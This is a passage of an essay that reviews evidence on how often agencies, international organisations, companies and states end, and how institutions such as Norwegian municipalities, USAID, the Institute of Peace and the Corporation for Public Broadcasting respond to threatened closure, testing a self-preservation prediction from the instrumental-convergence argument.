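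Many of the 218 organisations that died passed their work on. A successor replaced 61 of them, and another 40 merged with or joined another organisation. If these 101 are not counted as deaths, the share that died falls from 39% to 21%.

Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, used a narrower definition and compared major organisations with minor ones. They counted an organisation as dead if it no longer had three members, a secretariat or a full meeting at least once every ten years, and did not continue under another name or inside another body. They called an organisation "major" if at least half of the world's states belonged to it at some point, it had strong powers such as a court to settle disputes, or it had at least 50 staff. Of 153 major organisations, 16 had died (10%), compared with 124 of 381 minor ones (33%). None of the eleven organisations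 that met all three conditions had died.

Dijkstra and Debre then checked the doubtful cases by hand and raised the number of dead major bodies from 16 to 21, about 14% of all major bodies. One of the five additions was the League of Nations, which the original dataset had recorded as replaced by the United Nations rather than dead. They reclassified it because the United Nations had a different mandate, membership and headquarters.

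They suggest four reasons why major bodies last. Governments can find new uses for what a body has built up, as they did with NATO's command structure after the Cold War. Governments also put up with poor performance because negotiating a replacement is hard and the results are uncertain. The body's own officials can look for new tasks, and they can resist attempts to close it. Only these last two reasons are evidence for the self-preservation prediction, and we can't tell from a low death rate how much each of the four contributes.

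There is slight evidence that having more staff helps organisations survive. Among those with at least 50 staff, 5% had died, compared with 12% of those with a large membership and 13% of those with strong powers. But there were only six deaths in each group, and some organisations belong to more than one group. Governments may also give more staff to the organisations they want to keep. The comparison by membership has a similar problem, since successful organisations attract members and failing ones may lose them.

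In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that some kinds of withdrawal can hasten the end of an international organisation, but that the organisation can reform or become more resilient when the dominant state in a region leaves.

### Organisations that exist without functioning

An organisation can also stay open without doing what its members founded it to do. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 international organisations that aimed to promote free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She classified about 52% as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which continued to operate but made little progress towards their goals.

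To separate living organisations from zombies, Gray estimated how much the members of each organisation would normally trade with each other, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they shared a language, a border or a colonial history. If an organisation was active but its members traded less than this estimate, she counted it as a zombie. She counted an organisation as dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a standard directory, did not list it or listed it as inactive.

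This test is rough, because trade can be low for reasons no secretariat could fix, and an organisation may be useful in some other way. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade, but moved into security in 1990 and built what many experts regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Even so, 38% is high enough that survival is a poor guide to whether an international body is serving its mission. In the closure test, a zombie's C (what its mission gains if it continues) may be close to zero.

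An international organisation can survive even if its officials aren't fighting to keep it open. Member governments may find it easier to pay a small subscription than to negotiate a closure, or may want to keep the organisation in case they need it later.

### Companies

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counts a company as born in the year of its first sales report in a financial database and dead in the year the reports stopped. The half-life, or the time it takes for half of a group of companies to disappear, was about ten years. Estimates ranged from seven to twelve years depending on the method, and the lowest came from leaving out companies still alive at the end of the period.

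They also found that a company's risk of death hardly changed with age, so one that had been listed for fifty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had been listed for five. If the risk is constant, a half-life of ten years means that about 6.7% of the remaining companies disappear each year. Half are left after ten years, a quarter after twenty, and about one in a thousand after a century.

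A constant risk would be evidence against strong selection. In the earlier example of 100 charities, the average risk fell sharply because those that didn't fight closure disappeared first. If companies differed as much in their ability to survive, their average risk should also have fallen. Either they differ less, or something else, such as ageing products, raises the survivors' risk about as fast as selection lowers the average.

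But Loderer and Waelchli (2013), in *The End of the Corporate Life Cycle*, found that the risk does fall with age. They studied 10,219 American listed companies between 1978 and 2009, leaving out banks, utilities and companies listed for less than five years. They estimated that the risk was up to 35% lower for a 25-year-old company than for a 5-year-old one. Both takeover and financial failure became less likely with age, and the result held when they allowed for hidden differences between companies.

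The two studies measure age differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Daepp and colleagues counted from a company's first sales report in the database, whereas Loderer and Waelchli counted from the year of incorporation, which could be decades earlier. Loderer and Waelchli also accounted for size, debt, profitability and other factors. Daepp and colleagues noted that more companies may reach extreme old age than a constant risk would allow. Some companies have lasted for centuries, including the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, which was reputedly founded in 578 and went into liquidation only in 2006. The risk probably declines somewhat with age, at least among companies that are otherwise alike.

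Loderer and Waelchli, whose study gives the clearest evidence that old companies are safer, found little support for the idea that the decline occurs because managers of older companies get better at protecting their jobs. These managers were no more likely to adopt formal defences against takeover, and such defences could not account for the effect of age. Loderer and Waelchli prefer the explanation that older companies are already fairly well run and have few opportunities to grow, so a buyer has little to gain. They think that financial failure becomes less common because companies learn from experience and find it easier to borrow.

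The definition of death matters even more for companies than for agencies. Daepp and colleagues attribute 45% of company deaths to mergers and acquisitions, and only 8% to bankruptcy or liquidation. At a hazard rate of 6.7%, those shares give a listed company about a 3% chance each year of merging or being bought, and about a 0.5% chance of going bankrupt or liquidating. The 0.5% figure may be too low, because another 43% of the deaths were labelled "other" or "unlisted", and some of those companies may have been failing. Loderer and Waelchli classed 28% of exits as failures, using a broader definition that includes companies that a stock exchange removed because their share price was too low. About 7.7% of companies left their sample each year, so roughly 2% failed each year.

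| Sample | What counts as an ending | Rough yearly hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies existing in 1923 (Kaufman) | A break in the agency's organisational boundaries | 0.3% |
| New Deal organisations (Boin and colleagues) | Abolition, merger or split | 2.5% |
| US agencies created 1946–1997 (Lewis) | Abolition, or a change of name, location and functions | 3.8% |
| North American listed companies (Daepp and colleagues) | Sales reports stop, for any reason | 6.7% |
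| US listed companies (Loderer and Waelchli) | Takeover, failure or other departure from the stock market | 7.7% |

The table does not compare agencies and companies fairly, although it makes agencies look safer. Daepp and colleagues count a company as dead when it leaves the stock market, even if it carries on under private owners. Counting only bankruptcies and liquidations might well make companies look safer than Lewis's agencies. To find out whether public bodies are harder to close, a researcher would need to apply one definition of death to both.

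### States

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied the disappearance of states since 1816. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. This definition is narrower than most of those used for agencies because it excludes revolutions, even those that completely change the government.

Before 1945, most state deaths were violent, as when Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939. Since then, violent state deaths have been rare, though the conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 is an exception. East Germany ended peacefully in 1990 by joining West Germany.

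Under the closure test, states should resist hardest of all institutions, and most have armies to do so. But Fazal found that a state's location strongly affected its chances of survival, and that buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were especially likely to die, as Poland did even though it fought. Violent state deaths have also become rarer since 1945, probably more because potential conquerors have held back than because their targets have defended themselves better.

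### Why a long life is weak evidence

Survival statistics measure how often institutions survive, not how hard they try to. Suppose politicians try to close one agency in 8% of years, and it defeats half of those attempts. Its hazard rate is 4% a year, so it lasts about 25 years on average. Politicians try to close a second agency in only 2% of years, but it never resists. Its hazard rate is 2% a year, so it lasts about 50 years on average. Only the first agency fits the self-preservation prediction, yet the second lasts twice as long.

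Endings are just as hard to interpret. A company that accepts a generous offer from a competitor may be acting in its owners' best interests, and an agency that hands its staff and duties to a better-run department may be doing what is best for its mission. In both cases H, what the mission gains from closing, could be greater than C, so the convergence argument would predict the ending. The statistics would count these endings the same way as the closure of a charity that spent its last dollar on a hopeless legal battle.

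Death rates alone therefore can't confirm or refute the prediction. They do rule out the old view that institutions, and agencies in particular, are close to immortal. They also help us judge individual cases. If roughly one agency in 26 ends each year, finding a few that closed quietly is not surprising. To test the prediction, we would need to know how many times someone tried to close each institution, how it responded, and how much closing would have harmed its mission. These datasets record only the attempts that succeeded.

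## What institutions do when they are threatened with closure

Researchers know much more about how long institutions last than about what they do when someone tries to close them. Dommett and Skelcher (2014), in *Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform*, observed that scholars usually explained an agency's survival by its structure and had little evidence of how agencies respond to proposals to shrink or end them. Norwegian municipalities now provide good evidence, and some individual cases are well documented. Most of these institutions reacted to the threat, but some of their actions could not have kept them open.

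### Norwegian municipalities before a merger

Between 2014 and 2020, Norway cut the number of its municipalities from 428 to 356 through mergers, which the government meant to be mostly voluntary. *How Government Agencies React to Termination Threats* (Askim, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, 2020) treats the reform as a threat of termination, because a municipality that merges loses its council and separate budget. The study found that municipalities responded by "hoarding", which in this literature means a last-minute burst of spending, not saving.

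A municipality that is about to be merged has a strong incentive to spend its savings first. Suppose a village of 1,000 people with $1 million in savings is about to merge with a town of 9,000. If the village leaves the money in the bank, its residents will share it with everyone in the new municipality and get about $100,000 worth of benefit. If it builds a $1 million swimming pool first, they get a pool nearby that in effect costs them only that $100,000, and the townspeople pay the rest.

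Askim, Houlberg and Klausen (2025) measured the effect in *Local government amalgamations and pre-merger overspending* by comparing the 2015 to 2019 accounts of 107 municipalities that merged in 2020 with those of 298 that did not. Parliament approved the mergers in June 2017, so 2018 and 2019 were the last two years in which the merging municipalities fully controlled their finances. For each of those years, the researchers calculated how much the gap between the two groups had changed since 2015, which removes any permanent difference between them. They also adjusted for wealth, population and the strength of right-wing parties.

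In 2018 the merging municipalities spent more on running costs such as salaries and services, but not on investment, perhaps because buildings take time to plan and councillors had to agree where to put them. In 2019 they spent more on both. The increase in running costs was 2,990 kroner per resident, or 4.2% of the average municipality's spending. For investment it was 4,968 kroner, or 33% of the average. Together the increases came to nearly $900 per resident at the exchange rate of the time. The investment figure is less certain, because the two groups' investment trends already differed somewhat before 2017.

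The residents of the old municipalities benefited most, because a merged council can't move a school wing to another town and may find it hard to dismiss extra teachers. The smaller partners also raised their running costs by more, as one would expect from the village example. For each additional percentage point of the new municipality's population that a partner contributed, its increase was 44 kroner per resident smaller. A municipality with 10% of the new population would have raised its spending by about 1,760 kroner more per resident than one with 50%. But size made no clear difference to investment. Askim and colleagues think the incentive to build something permanent was strong enough to tempt the larger partners too.

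This shows that institutions respond to the prospect of their own end, but it isn't good evidence for the self-preservation prediction. Parliament had already decided on the mergers by 2018, and building a new swimming pool was not going to reverse that decision. *Fiscal easing in local governments facing potential merger* (Askim, Houlberg and Klausen, 2022) adds that municipalities start to loosen their finances before they know that a merger will happen, and even when they want to merge and so aren't trying to survive.

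Assuming the municipality's mission is to serve its present residents, the spending raises H (the gain from closing) in the closure test and leaves C (the gain from continuing) about the same. A municipality with that mission should expect a merged council to care about other people too, so it has a reason to spend money the new council could redirect on buildings, which the new council can't redirect. The convergence argument does predict this, but as a way to use resources for an existing goal and protect that goal from a successor. The municipality is also pursuing its goal at its neighbours' expense.

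Leaders who took part in one merger gave a similar explanation. *Bargaining, Strategy and Opportunism* (2022), a master's thesis, draws on interviews with eight political leaders from the four municipalities that became Sunnfjord in 2020. Those from the smaller municipalities said they had wanted to secure core local services while they still could, and some informants also mentioned the advantage of sharing the cost. Hoarding by the smaller partners was tolerated to some extent for the sake of a successful merger. We should be cautious about politicians' accounts of their own motives. Councillors who hoped for seats on the new council also had a reason to please local voters.

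But self-interest on behalf of residents doesn't seem to fully explain how politicians behave before a merger. *The Moderating Effects of Social Norms on Pre-merger Overspending* (Askim and Houlberg, 2023) reports a survey experiment with over 3,000 Norwegian local politicians. They supported hoarding less when the money would come from debt instead of savings, and less when they expected the other municipalities in the merger not to hoard. Neither condition changes the financial incentive, since the merged municipality loses as much from a new debt as from an empty savings account, and the village pays a tenth of the cost of its pool whatever the town does. The politicians apparently felt some obligation to their future partners, which limited how far they would exploit them.

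The experiment measured what politicians said they would support, not what they spent. But municipal accounts are consistent with its results, since the merging municipalities paid for their extra spending mainly by running down surpluses and savings. On average, their long-term debt did not rise relative to that of other municipalities. This may be partly because Norwegian municipalities can legally borrow for investment but not for running costs. The government had also proposed limiting merging municipalities' borrowing until the mergers were complete, but dropped the idea after protests from local government and opposition parties. The limit would not have affected most of the extra spending anyway.

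### International secretariats

The permanent staff of an international body, called its secretariat, can also try to keep it alive by finding new tasks or resisting closure. Dijkstra and Debre's example of a new task is peacekeeping, which the United Nations' founding charter did not envisage but which successive secretaries-general helped make central to the organization. Officials can resist closure by defending the body's record in public and seeking help from friendly governments.

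Taking on new work is weak evidence of a wish to survive, because it may also serve the mission. An organisation devoted to peace has good reason to take up peacekeeping whether or not anyone is threatening to close it. Open resistance is easier to interpret, but it needs capable leaders, resources and allies. Dijkstra and Debre examined two bodies that lacked some or all of these.

The League of Nations, which governments founded after the First World War to prevent another, had lost most of its credibility by 1939. Its secretary-general, Joseph Avenol, had done little to defend it against the major powers, and on the day Germany annexed Austria he was planting trees on the League's lawn. He resigned in 1940. His deputy, Sean Lester, stayed in Geneva with a much smaller staff, while other officials moved to places such as Princeton, Montreal and London.

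These officials did make some effort to preserve the League. Lester thought it essential to keep part of it alive in Geneva, and in 1944 officials drafted a report to improve its image. But they had little money and no Swiss support. League officials went to the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations, but nobody had assigned them seats. The member states dissolved the League the following year.

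It isn't clear that the League should have fought harder. The United States had never joined it, and the Soviet Union was hostile because the League had expelled it in 1939. Both were willing to join a new organisation, so by the standard of preventing war, H was probably greater than C. Lester's stated aim was to keep the ideals of international cooperation alive until after the war, and the United Nations could do that under a different name. About 200 League officials went on to work for the United Nations, so many also had a personal reason to accept the change. We therefore can't tell whether concern for the mission, their own prospects or weakness best explains why they didn't fight harder.

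The other case was the International Refugee Organization, a temporary body that governments created in 1946 to help 1.5 million refugees and displaced people in Europe. Its international staff fell from nearly 2,900 in 1949 to 677 by the end of 1951, and it closed in 1952. The United States paid more than half of its budget and wanted it shut. Dijkstra and Debre mention failed attempts to widen its mandate, but they found little evidence that its own staff tried to do so. The staff concentrated on handing over their responsibilities in an orderly way, mainly to the countries where the refugees were living.

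Whether this case fits the prediction depends on how broadly we define the organisation's mission. If the mission was to deal with displaced people in Western Europe, the organisation had largely succeeded, so C was small and closing without a fight fits the prediction. If it was to help refugees everywhere, a lot of work remained, and the new UN High Commissioner for Refugees began with a budget of $300,000 and no UN money for operations, compared with the old organisation's operating budget of about $151 million. On this definition, C was well above H, and the staff's failure to resist counts against the prediction unless they rightly judged that the United States would block them. The narrower definition seems more natural for a body that governments had set up as temporary.

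Dijkstra and Debre chose two organisations that ceased to exist, so their cases show that a large staff isn't enough to ensure survival but can't be used to estimate how often resistance succeeds.

### Two American agencies in 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration moved to close or drastically shrink several federal bodies. Two of them, the United States Institute of Peace and the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), responded very differently.

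Congress founded the United States Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent body that works to end wars abroad. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* traces the dispute to Trump's executive order of 19 February 2025. According to testimony reported in Good Morning America's *Judge denies effort to reinstate US Institute of Peace board*, the Institute had heard by 8 March that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, were studying its security. On 14 March the White House dismissed board members by email, DOGE staff arrived at the headquarters, and the Institute refused to let them in.

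The DOGE team came back three days later. The Institute's staff called the police to report trespassing, but Newsday reported that the police then heard from someone they described as the Institute's acting president, who said he couldn't get into the building. This was apparently Kenneth Jackson, whom the administration had just put in charge. A timeline from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes what happened next. The Institute's engineers removed lock cylinders so that a departing security contractor's key would no longer work. At about 5:30 p.m. a staff member opened the door to the police, and an officer held it open for Jackson and the DOGE team. The staff member started another lockdown, but the police found ways around it and escorted staff out.

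The Institute and five board members sued the next day. Judge Beryl Howell called the events "deeply troubling" but refused immediate intervention. JURIST's *Federal court declines to block DOGE takeover of US Institute of Peace* (2025) reports that she doubted the Institute would win, because the law defines it as an independent nonprofit corporation but also has the president appoint its leaders. In May she ruled for the Institute and called Trump's actions a "gross usurpation of power", according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules Trump lacks authority to dismantle US Institute* (2025).

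The ruling did not secure the Institute's independence. By December 2025 the administration controlled the building and had put Trump's name on it. The dismissed board members were still in court the following autumn, when they won an order that stopped the administration from carving the name into the stone. Raw Story's *Judges twisted the knife on 'terrified' Trump's legacy obsession* (2026) reported that the order would last only until the court decided the main case, with arguments due in November.

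USAID, the main American foreign aid agency, was far larger than the Institute, but as an organisation it mostly complied. Its leaders answered to the president, and the agency dismissed most of its employees. The opposition came from staff, contractors and aid groups, and even they were slow to act. Devex describes an initial silence in the aid industry before a handful of those affected went to court in early February.

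Two staff unions sued on 6 February, and Oxfam America, an aid charity, later joined them. Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the unions, gives the case's history in *American Foreign Service Ass'n v. Trump*. For about two weeks, a judge stopped the administration from putting employees on leave or recalling them from abroad. He then lifted the order, and the mass dismissals followed. He threw out the case in July. An appeals court heard arguments in April 2026 but had not ruled by June.

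Another group of USAID employees briefly succeeded in court. In March 2025 Judge Theodore Chuang blocked further steps to shut the agency and ordered DOGE to restore employees' access to their computer systems. Michigan Public (2025) reported that by then the administration had ended most of the agency's programmes and only a couple of hundred staff remained. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), an appeals court suspended the order ten days later and suggested that the employees should have directed their constitutional claims at the administration.

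Litigation continued throughout 2026, but much of it could no longer save the agency. In April, former contractors won permission to pursue a claim that the government had terminated their agreements in bad faith (Bloomberg Government, *USAID Contractors Can Proceed With DOGE Terminations Lawsuit*, 2026). In December, former employees and their unions obtained an emergency order blocking the release of more internal USAID documents. The American Foreign Service Association's *Federal Court Blocks Trump Administration from Publishing Sensitive USAID Materials* says that earlier releases had exposed the names of people who worked with the agency in dangerous places. These cases concern money owed and people's safety, so they are weak evidence about self-preservation.

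### Why the effort was so small

Judged by its own mission, USAID had a lot to lose. It had managed tens of billions of dollars of aid a year, and the administration cancelled most of its programmes instead of handing them to someone else, so C was far greater than H. A few lawsuits cost very little in comparison, and the resistance therefore fell far below C − H.

But C − H is an upper limit, and an institution has no reason to reach it if further effort won't help. If C − H is 8 units and a new lawsuit would raise the chance of survival from 10% to 15%, the lawsuit is worth at most 0.4 units. It may be worth almost nothing if the courts can't act before the staff and programmes are gone. Low effort is therefore evidence against the prediction only if the institution still had something useful to try.

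The Institute resisted closure harder than USAID did, although USAID had more at stake. The Institute had its own board, headquarters and security arrangements, as well as a plausible claim that the president couldn't simply take it over, whereas USAID's management was already under his control. This suggests that how hard an institution resists depends more on its independence than on how much closure would harm its mission. The conclusion is tentative, because two agencies that attracted a lot of press coverage are unlikely to be typical.

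An institution's leaders decide whether it sues, negotiates or obeys, so once the president has replaced them, the people who want to resist no longer speak for it. The law on removing such leaders was still unsettled in November 2026, when Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reported that a federal appeals court was considering the administration's bid to remove members of two obscure government boards.

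The courts also restricted what employees could argue. In February 2025 the judge in the unions' case said that for the time being he could decide only the employment claims. JURIST's *US federal judge declines to block Trump overhaul of USAID* (2025) quotes him as saying that one side considered USAID's work essential to human flourishing while the other thought it was doing the opposite, and that the court could not choose between them. When he dismissed the case in July, he held that Congress had assigned such personnel disputes to administrative review, as Devex's *Judge dismisses lawsuits challenging Trump's USAID dismantling* explains. Even employees who cared mostly about foreign aid therefore had to argue about their jobs to have a chance of being heard, so it is risky to infer from the lawsuits that employees were mainly protecting themselves.

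Personal risk probably held people back as well. An employee who defies an order may lose her job sooner or be arrested, and her defiance alone is unlikely to save the agency. Even if everyone would prefer to resist together, each person may reasonably wait for someone else to go first. The Institute's staff went further than most, but they let the police in and left under escort. They had called the police themselves and may have expected help. They may also have thought that keeping the Institute open wasn't worth a physical fight with the police, much as Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to advance his other goals.

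## Institutions that chose to close

An institution dissolves itself when its own decision-makers close it even though they could have kept it going. The convergence argument predicts this whenever the mission would gain more from closing (H) than from continuing (C). Leaders of charities, public bodies and states usually lack the financial reasons to close that moved company managers, but some have closed their institutions anyway. Their reasons include having reached their goal, having set an end date in advance, believing that the public would do better without the institution, and fearing that continuing would do harm.

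### Goals reached

The lawyer Evan Wolfson founded Freedom to Marry in 2003 to win marriage for same-sex couples throughout the United States. The Supreme Court granted it in June 2015, and within days Wolfson said that "the right thing to do is shut it down". He had tentatively planned this for months, according to an NPR report carried by WEAA (2015). He told Associations Now (2015) that the group had always been a campaign for one goal, which it had now achieved.

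The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2015) reported that by October the group had closed its Washington office, stopped asking for donations and begun to lay off its staff. Other charities hired some of them. The group closed for good in early 2016. According to Dallas Voice, it left archives at Yale University, an oral history project at the University of California, Berkeley, and a website of lessons for other campaigns.

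The group closed voluntarily. It had just won a famous victory and could have used its staff and donors for a new cause, as the March of Dimes did after polio. Its original mission gave it little reason to continue, so closing fits the prediction. The closure also counts against the staff explanation, but it is fairly weak evidence because the employees were in demand elsewhere and had less to lose than most.

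The best argument for keeping Freedom to Marry open was that a legal victory may need defending. Reason, an American magazine, relayed a sociologist's warning that some Southern states resisted school desegregation for years after the Supreme Court ordered it. If the same had happened with marriage, C would have been well above zero. But other organisations could defend the victory. In 2022, six years after Freedom to Marry closed, many people feared that the Court might reverse itself, and Congress passed a law requiring the federal government and every state to recognise existing same-sex marriages.

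The American Foundation for Equal Rights, a second marriage group, which had challenged California's ban on same-sex marriage in court, also closed soon after the ruling. The Advocate (2015) called the closure unexpected. Larger gay-rights organisations with broader missions carried on, as the argument predicts, because most of their work was unfinished.

The American Anti-Slavery Society faced a harder decision in May 1865. Congress had approved the Thirteenth Amendment, which would abolish slavery, and the states seemed almost certain to ratify it. *Annual Meeting of the American Anti-Slavery Society*, from The Liberator Files, reproduces the meeting notice, which described three views among the members. Some wanted to dissolve the society at once, some to wait until ratification was official, and others to continue until Black Americans had all their civil rights.

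William Lloyd Garrison, the society's president, proposed dissolving it. He called it "an anomaly, a solecism, an absurdity" to keep an anti-slavery society going after slavery had ended. He agreed that abolitionists should campaign for Black men's right to vote, but he didn't think this society was the right body to do it. A week before the vote, his ally Oliver Johnson had urged him to make that distinction clear. Johnson wrote in *Letter from Oliver Johnson* that closing would let them adjust to their duties and perform them better, not shirk them. Some members were also attached to the society for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. Wright told Garrison in *Letter from Henry Clarke Wright* that the thought of disbanding made him sad, but he still voted for it.

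Wendell Phillips, who led the other side, wanted to continue until the freedom of Black Americans was "beyond peril". Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become one of the movement's best-known speakers, gave two main reasons to agree. One was that the society had done such work before. Douglass's *In What New Skin Will the Old Snake Come Forth?* describes how the society had sent him to Rhode Island more than twenty years earlier to fight a proposed state constitution because it contained the word "white". Everyone had accepted that as anti-slavery work, so he saw no reason to exclude such work now.

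Douglass's other reason was that the amendment left too much undone. Southern legislatures could still stop Black people from voting, carrying arms or testifying in court. A white man could then break into a Black family's home, attack them and go unpunished if only Black people saw it. He held that slavery would not be abolished "until the black man has the ballot".

The delegates rejected Garrison's resolution by 118 votes to 48. They still offered him another term as president, but he declined, and Phillips took his place.

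In the closure test's terms, the two sides disagreed about the society's final goal and about how well others could pursue it. If the goal was to end the legal ownership of people, C was close to zero. If it was equality under the law, most of the work remained, and H depended on whether another organisation would take it up. The society's 1833 founding constitution supports Douglass, since it committed members to seeking equal civil privileges for Black Americans as well as abolition. His view gained further support before the end of 1865, when Mississippi and South Carolina passed "Black Codes" that severely restricted the freedom of former slaves.

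So the decision to continue fits the self-preservation prediction, unless Phillips and Douglass had stretched the goal to keep the society alive. Later events make that unlikely. According to House Divided, a Dickinson College history site, the society under Phillips was much depleted, and he put nearly all his energy into the struggle for Black equality over the next five years. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting, and the society dissolved itself. If anything, it may have closed too early, because Southern states later found ways to take the vote away again.

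### An end fixed in advance

A foundation with an endowment can decide its own lifespan more freely than most institutions, because it doesn't need to raise money to keep operating. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops, founded Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982 and gave it almost everything he had. In 2002 its board decided to spend the whole endowment. The foundation made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away about $8 billion.

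The Gates Foundation plans to do the same on a larger scale. Bill Gates announced in May 2025 that it would spend about $200 billion over the next twenty years and close at the end of 2045. He and Melinda French Gates had originally planned for it to close several decades after their deaths. At both foundations, a living founder had the most influence over the decision, and no outsider was threatening to close either one.

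Neither foundation had run out of problems to solve, so C was large. For a foundation that spends its endowment before it closes, H is the good that the spending does, and H is greater than C if a dollar achieves more now than later. Suppose $5,000 prevents one death today. If the foundation invests the money at 5% a year after inflation, it will have about $13,300 in twenty years. Waiting is better only if preventing a death then costs less than $13,300. Gates thinks that many of the problems he works on are urgent and that other rich people will be able to pay for later ones. On those assumptions, H is greater than C, and the argument predicts that the foundation will spend its money and close.

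Founders may also worry that later trustees will use the money for other purposes. While an institution that distrusts its likely successor has a reason to continue, one that distrusts its own future leaders has a reason to finish its work under leaders it trusts. In that case the predictions of goal preservation and self-preservation conflict, and closing early to protect a founder's purpose is consistent with Bostrom's ranking of goals above survival.

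The founders also had personal reasons to close. Feeney wanted to see the results of his giving while he was alive, and Gates has said that he is determined not to die rich. We therefore can't tell from these two cases what a founder would do if closing served the mission but not his own wishes. The Gates closure is also still a plan. Gates has already changed the date once, and if he is no longer in charge by 2045, trustees will have to carry it out, with thousands of colleagues and grantees to consider.

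### A regulator that helped to abolish itself

For four decades the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between which US cities and how much they could charge. In 1975 a group of its own staff recommended ending most of these controls within three to five years. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became chairman in 1977, let airlines cut fares and compete on more routes, and he supported the 1978 law that deregulated the industry. The law phased out the Board's powers over routes and fares and closed the Board at the start of 1985. The Department of Transportation took over some of its staff and its remaining duties, such as consumer protection and subsidies for flights to small towns.

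Only Congress could close the Board, so this was not strictly self-dissolution. The Board's leaders also faced some political pressure. Senator Edward Kennedy had held critical hearings in 1975, and both President Ford and President Carter favoured deregulation. But most airlines opposed deregulation at first, so a chairman who wanted to protect the Board would have had powerful allies. Kahn instead used the Board's existing powers to show that competition could work.

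Whether the case fits the prediction depends on the Board's mission. If the mission was to control fares and routes, closing the Board ended it, and Kahn's support for closure counts against the prediction. If the mission was to give the public good air travel at a reasonable price, and competition would do this better than regulation, H was greater than C. The broader reading is reasonable because the law required the Board to act in the public interest.

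Kahn had little to lose. He had an academic career to return to, and he left before the end of 1978 to advise Carter on inflation. The Board's permanent employees had more at stake, which resembles the pattern in company liquidations.

### Closing because continuing looked worse

C can also be negative, if staying open is likely to damage an institution's mission. The leaders of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) gave this as their reason for closing it. Congress created the CPB in 1967 to pass federal money to public radio and television stations, and took away its funding in July 2025. The board could have kept it as an empty shell, as MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026) reports, but announced on 5 January 2026 that it would dissolve it. The board had voted unanimously to do so on 10 December, according to the Washington Examiner's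 *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026).

The board feared that the government would take over the CPB's shell. Radio World's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Votes to Dissolve* quotes the concern that it might be open to "future political manipulation or misuse". The fear had some basis, since presidents appoint the CPB's directors and Donald Trump had already tried to remove three of them. Media scholar Josh Shepperd suggested in CJR's *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means* (2026) that the board may have had Voice of America in mind, a government-funded broadcaster whose parent agency Trump's appointees had taken over.

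The argument for keeping the shell was that a later Congress might want to fund it again. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the administration captures the shell and does 8 units of harm with it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a friendlier Congress revives it, which would be worth 10 units more than starting a new body. Keeping the shell is then worth 2 − 4 = −2 units, so the board should close it. If the chance of revival were 50%, keeping the shell would be worth 5 − 4 = 1 unit, so the board should keep it.

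Experts disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to start again. Rodney Benson, another media scholar, told CJR that closing "makes sense" and that a future government could build a sturdier replacement. Shepperd thought closure was "catastrophic" because it removed the government's means of paying for public media under existing law. He added that the CPB might have decided differently with assurances about future funding, which is what we would expect if the board was weighing the mission.

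The decision therefore fits the prediction if the board judged the risk of capture correctly, but it was only partly voluntary. Congress had already ended the CPB's main work, and only about 30 staff still had jobs there to protect. Radio Ink's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Officially Votes to Disband* reports that the board planned to distribute the remaining money as Congress had intended and to preserve the archives through two partners.

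NPR's *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* reported a year after the cuts that public media had laid off more than 500 people, although listeners and philanthropists had given more. ABC News' *Public Media Co's bridge fund for nonprofit radio stations* (2026) reported that by October a private fund that began by rescuing stations was moving on to helping them change how they operate. The layoffs followed from the loss of federal money, and keeping an unfunded organization open would not have prevented them.

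The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that began fighting the Turkish state in 1984, has announced its dissolution but not completed it. The conflict has killed more than 40,000 people, according to estimates in Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). The PKK's founder, Abdullah Öcalan, who has been in a Turkish prison since 1999, called on the group in February 2025 to lay down its arms and dissolve, and in May it announced that it would. Its leaders said that Kurds could now pursue their cause through democratic politics, and a pro-Kurdish party already had seats in the Turkish parliament.

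Since then the PKK has given up territory and some weapons. One group of fighters publicly burned their guns, and the main withdrawal from Turkey began in October 2025. A year later the leadership said the last fighters had left, but nobody has independently counted the fighters or the weapons, according to The Levant Files' *PKK Says Its Last Fighters Have Left Turkey* (2026). Anka Haber's *PKK’dan süreç açıklaması* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the PKK said it had emptied more than ten fortified caves near the border and that the government now had to act.

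The Turkish parliament passed a law in August, by 468 votes to 88, that lets some PKK members return and postpones their prosecution. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026), the law takes effect for them only after the security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist in practice and surrendered all its weapons, and the National Security Council then confirms the finding.

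That finding was late, and according to soL Haber's *Öcalan'ın yeni bir çağrı yapacağı iddia edilmişti* (2026), the delay postponed a new call that Öcalan was due to make on 27 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *Security council reaffirms ‘terror-free Türkiye’ commitment* reports that the day before, the Council had praised "tangible progress" but also heard a briefing on operations against the PKK. A parliamentary committee to monitor the process met for the first time on 4 December, but two opposition parties refused to join, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Monitoring panel holds first meeting on anti-terror bid*.

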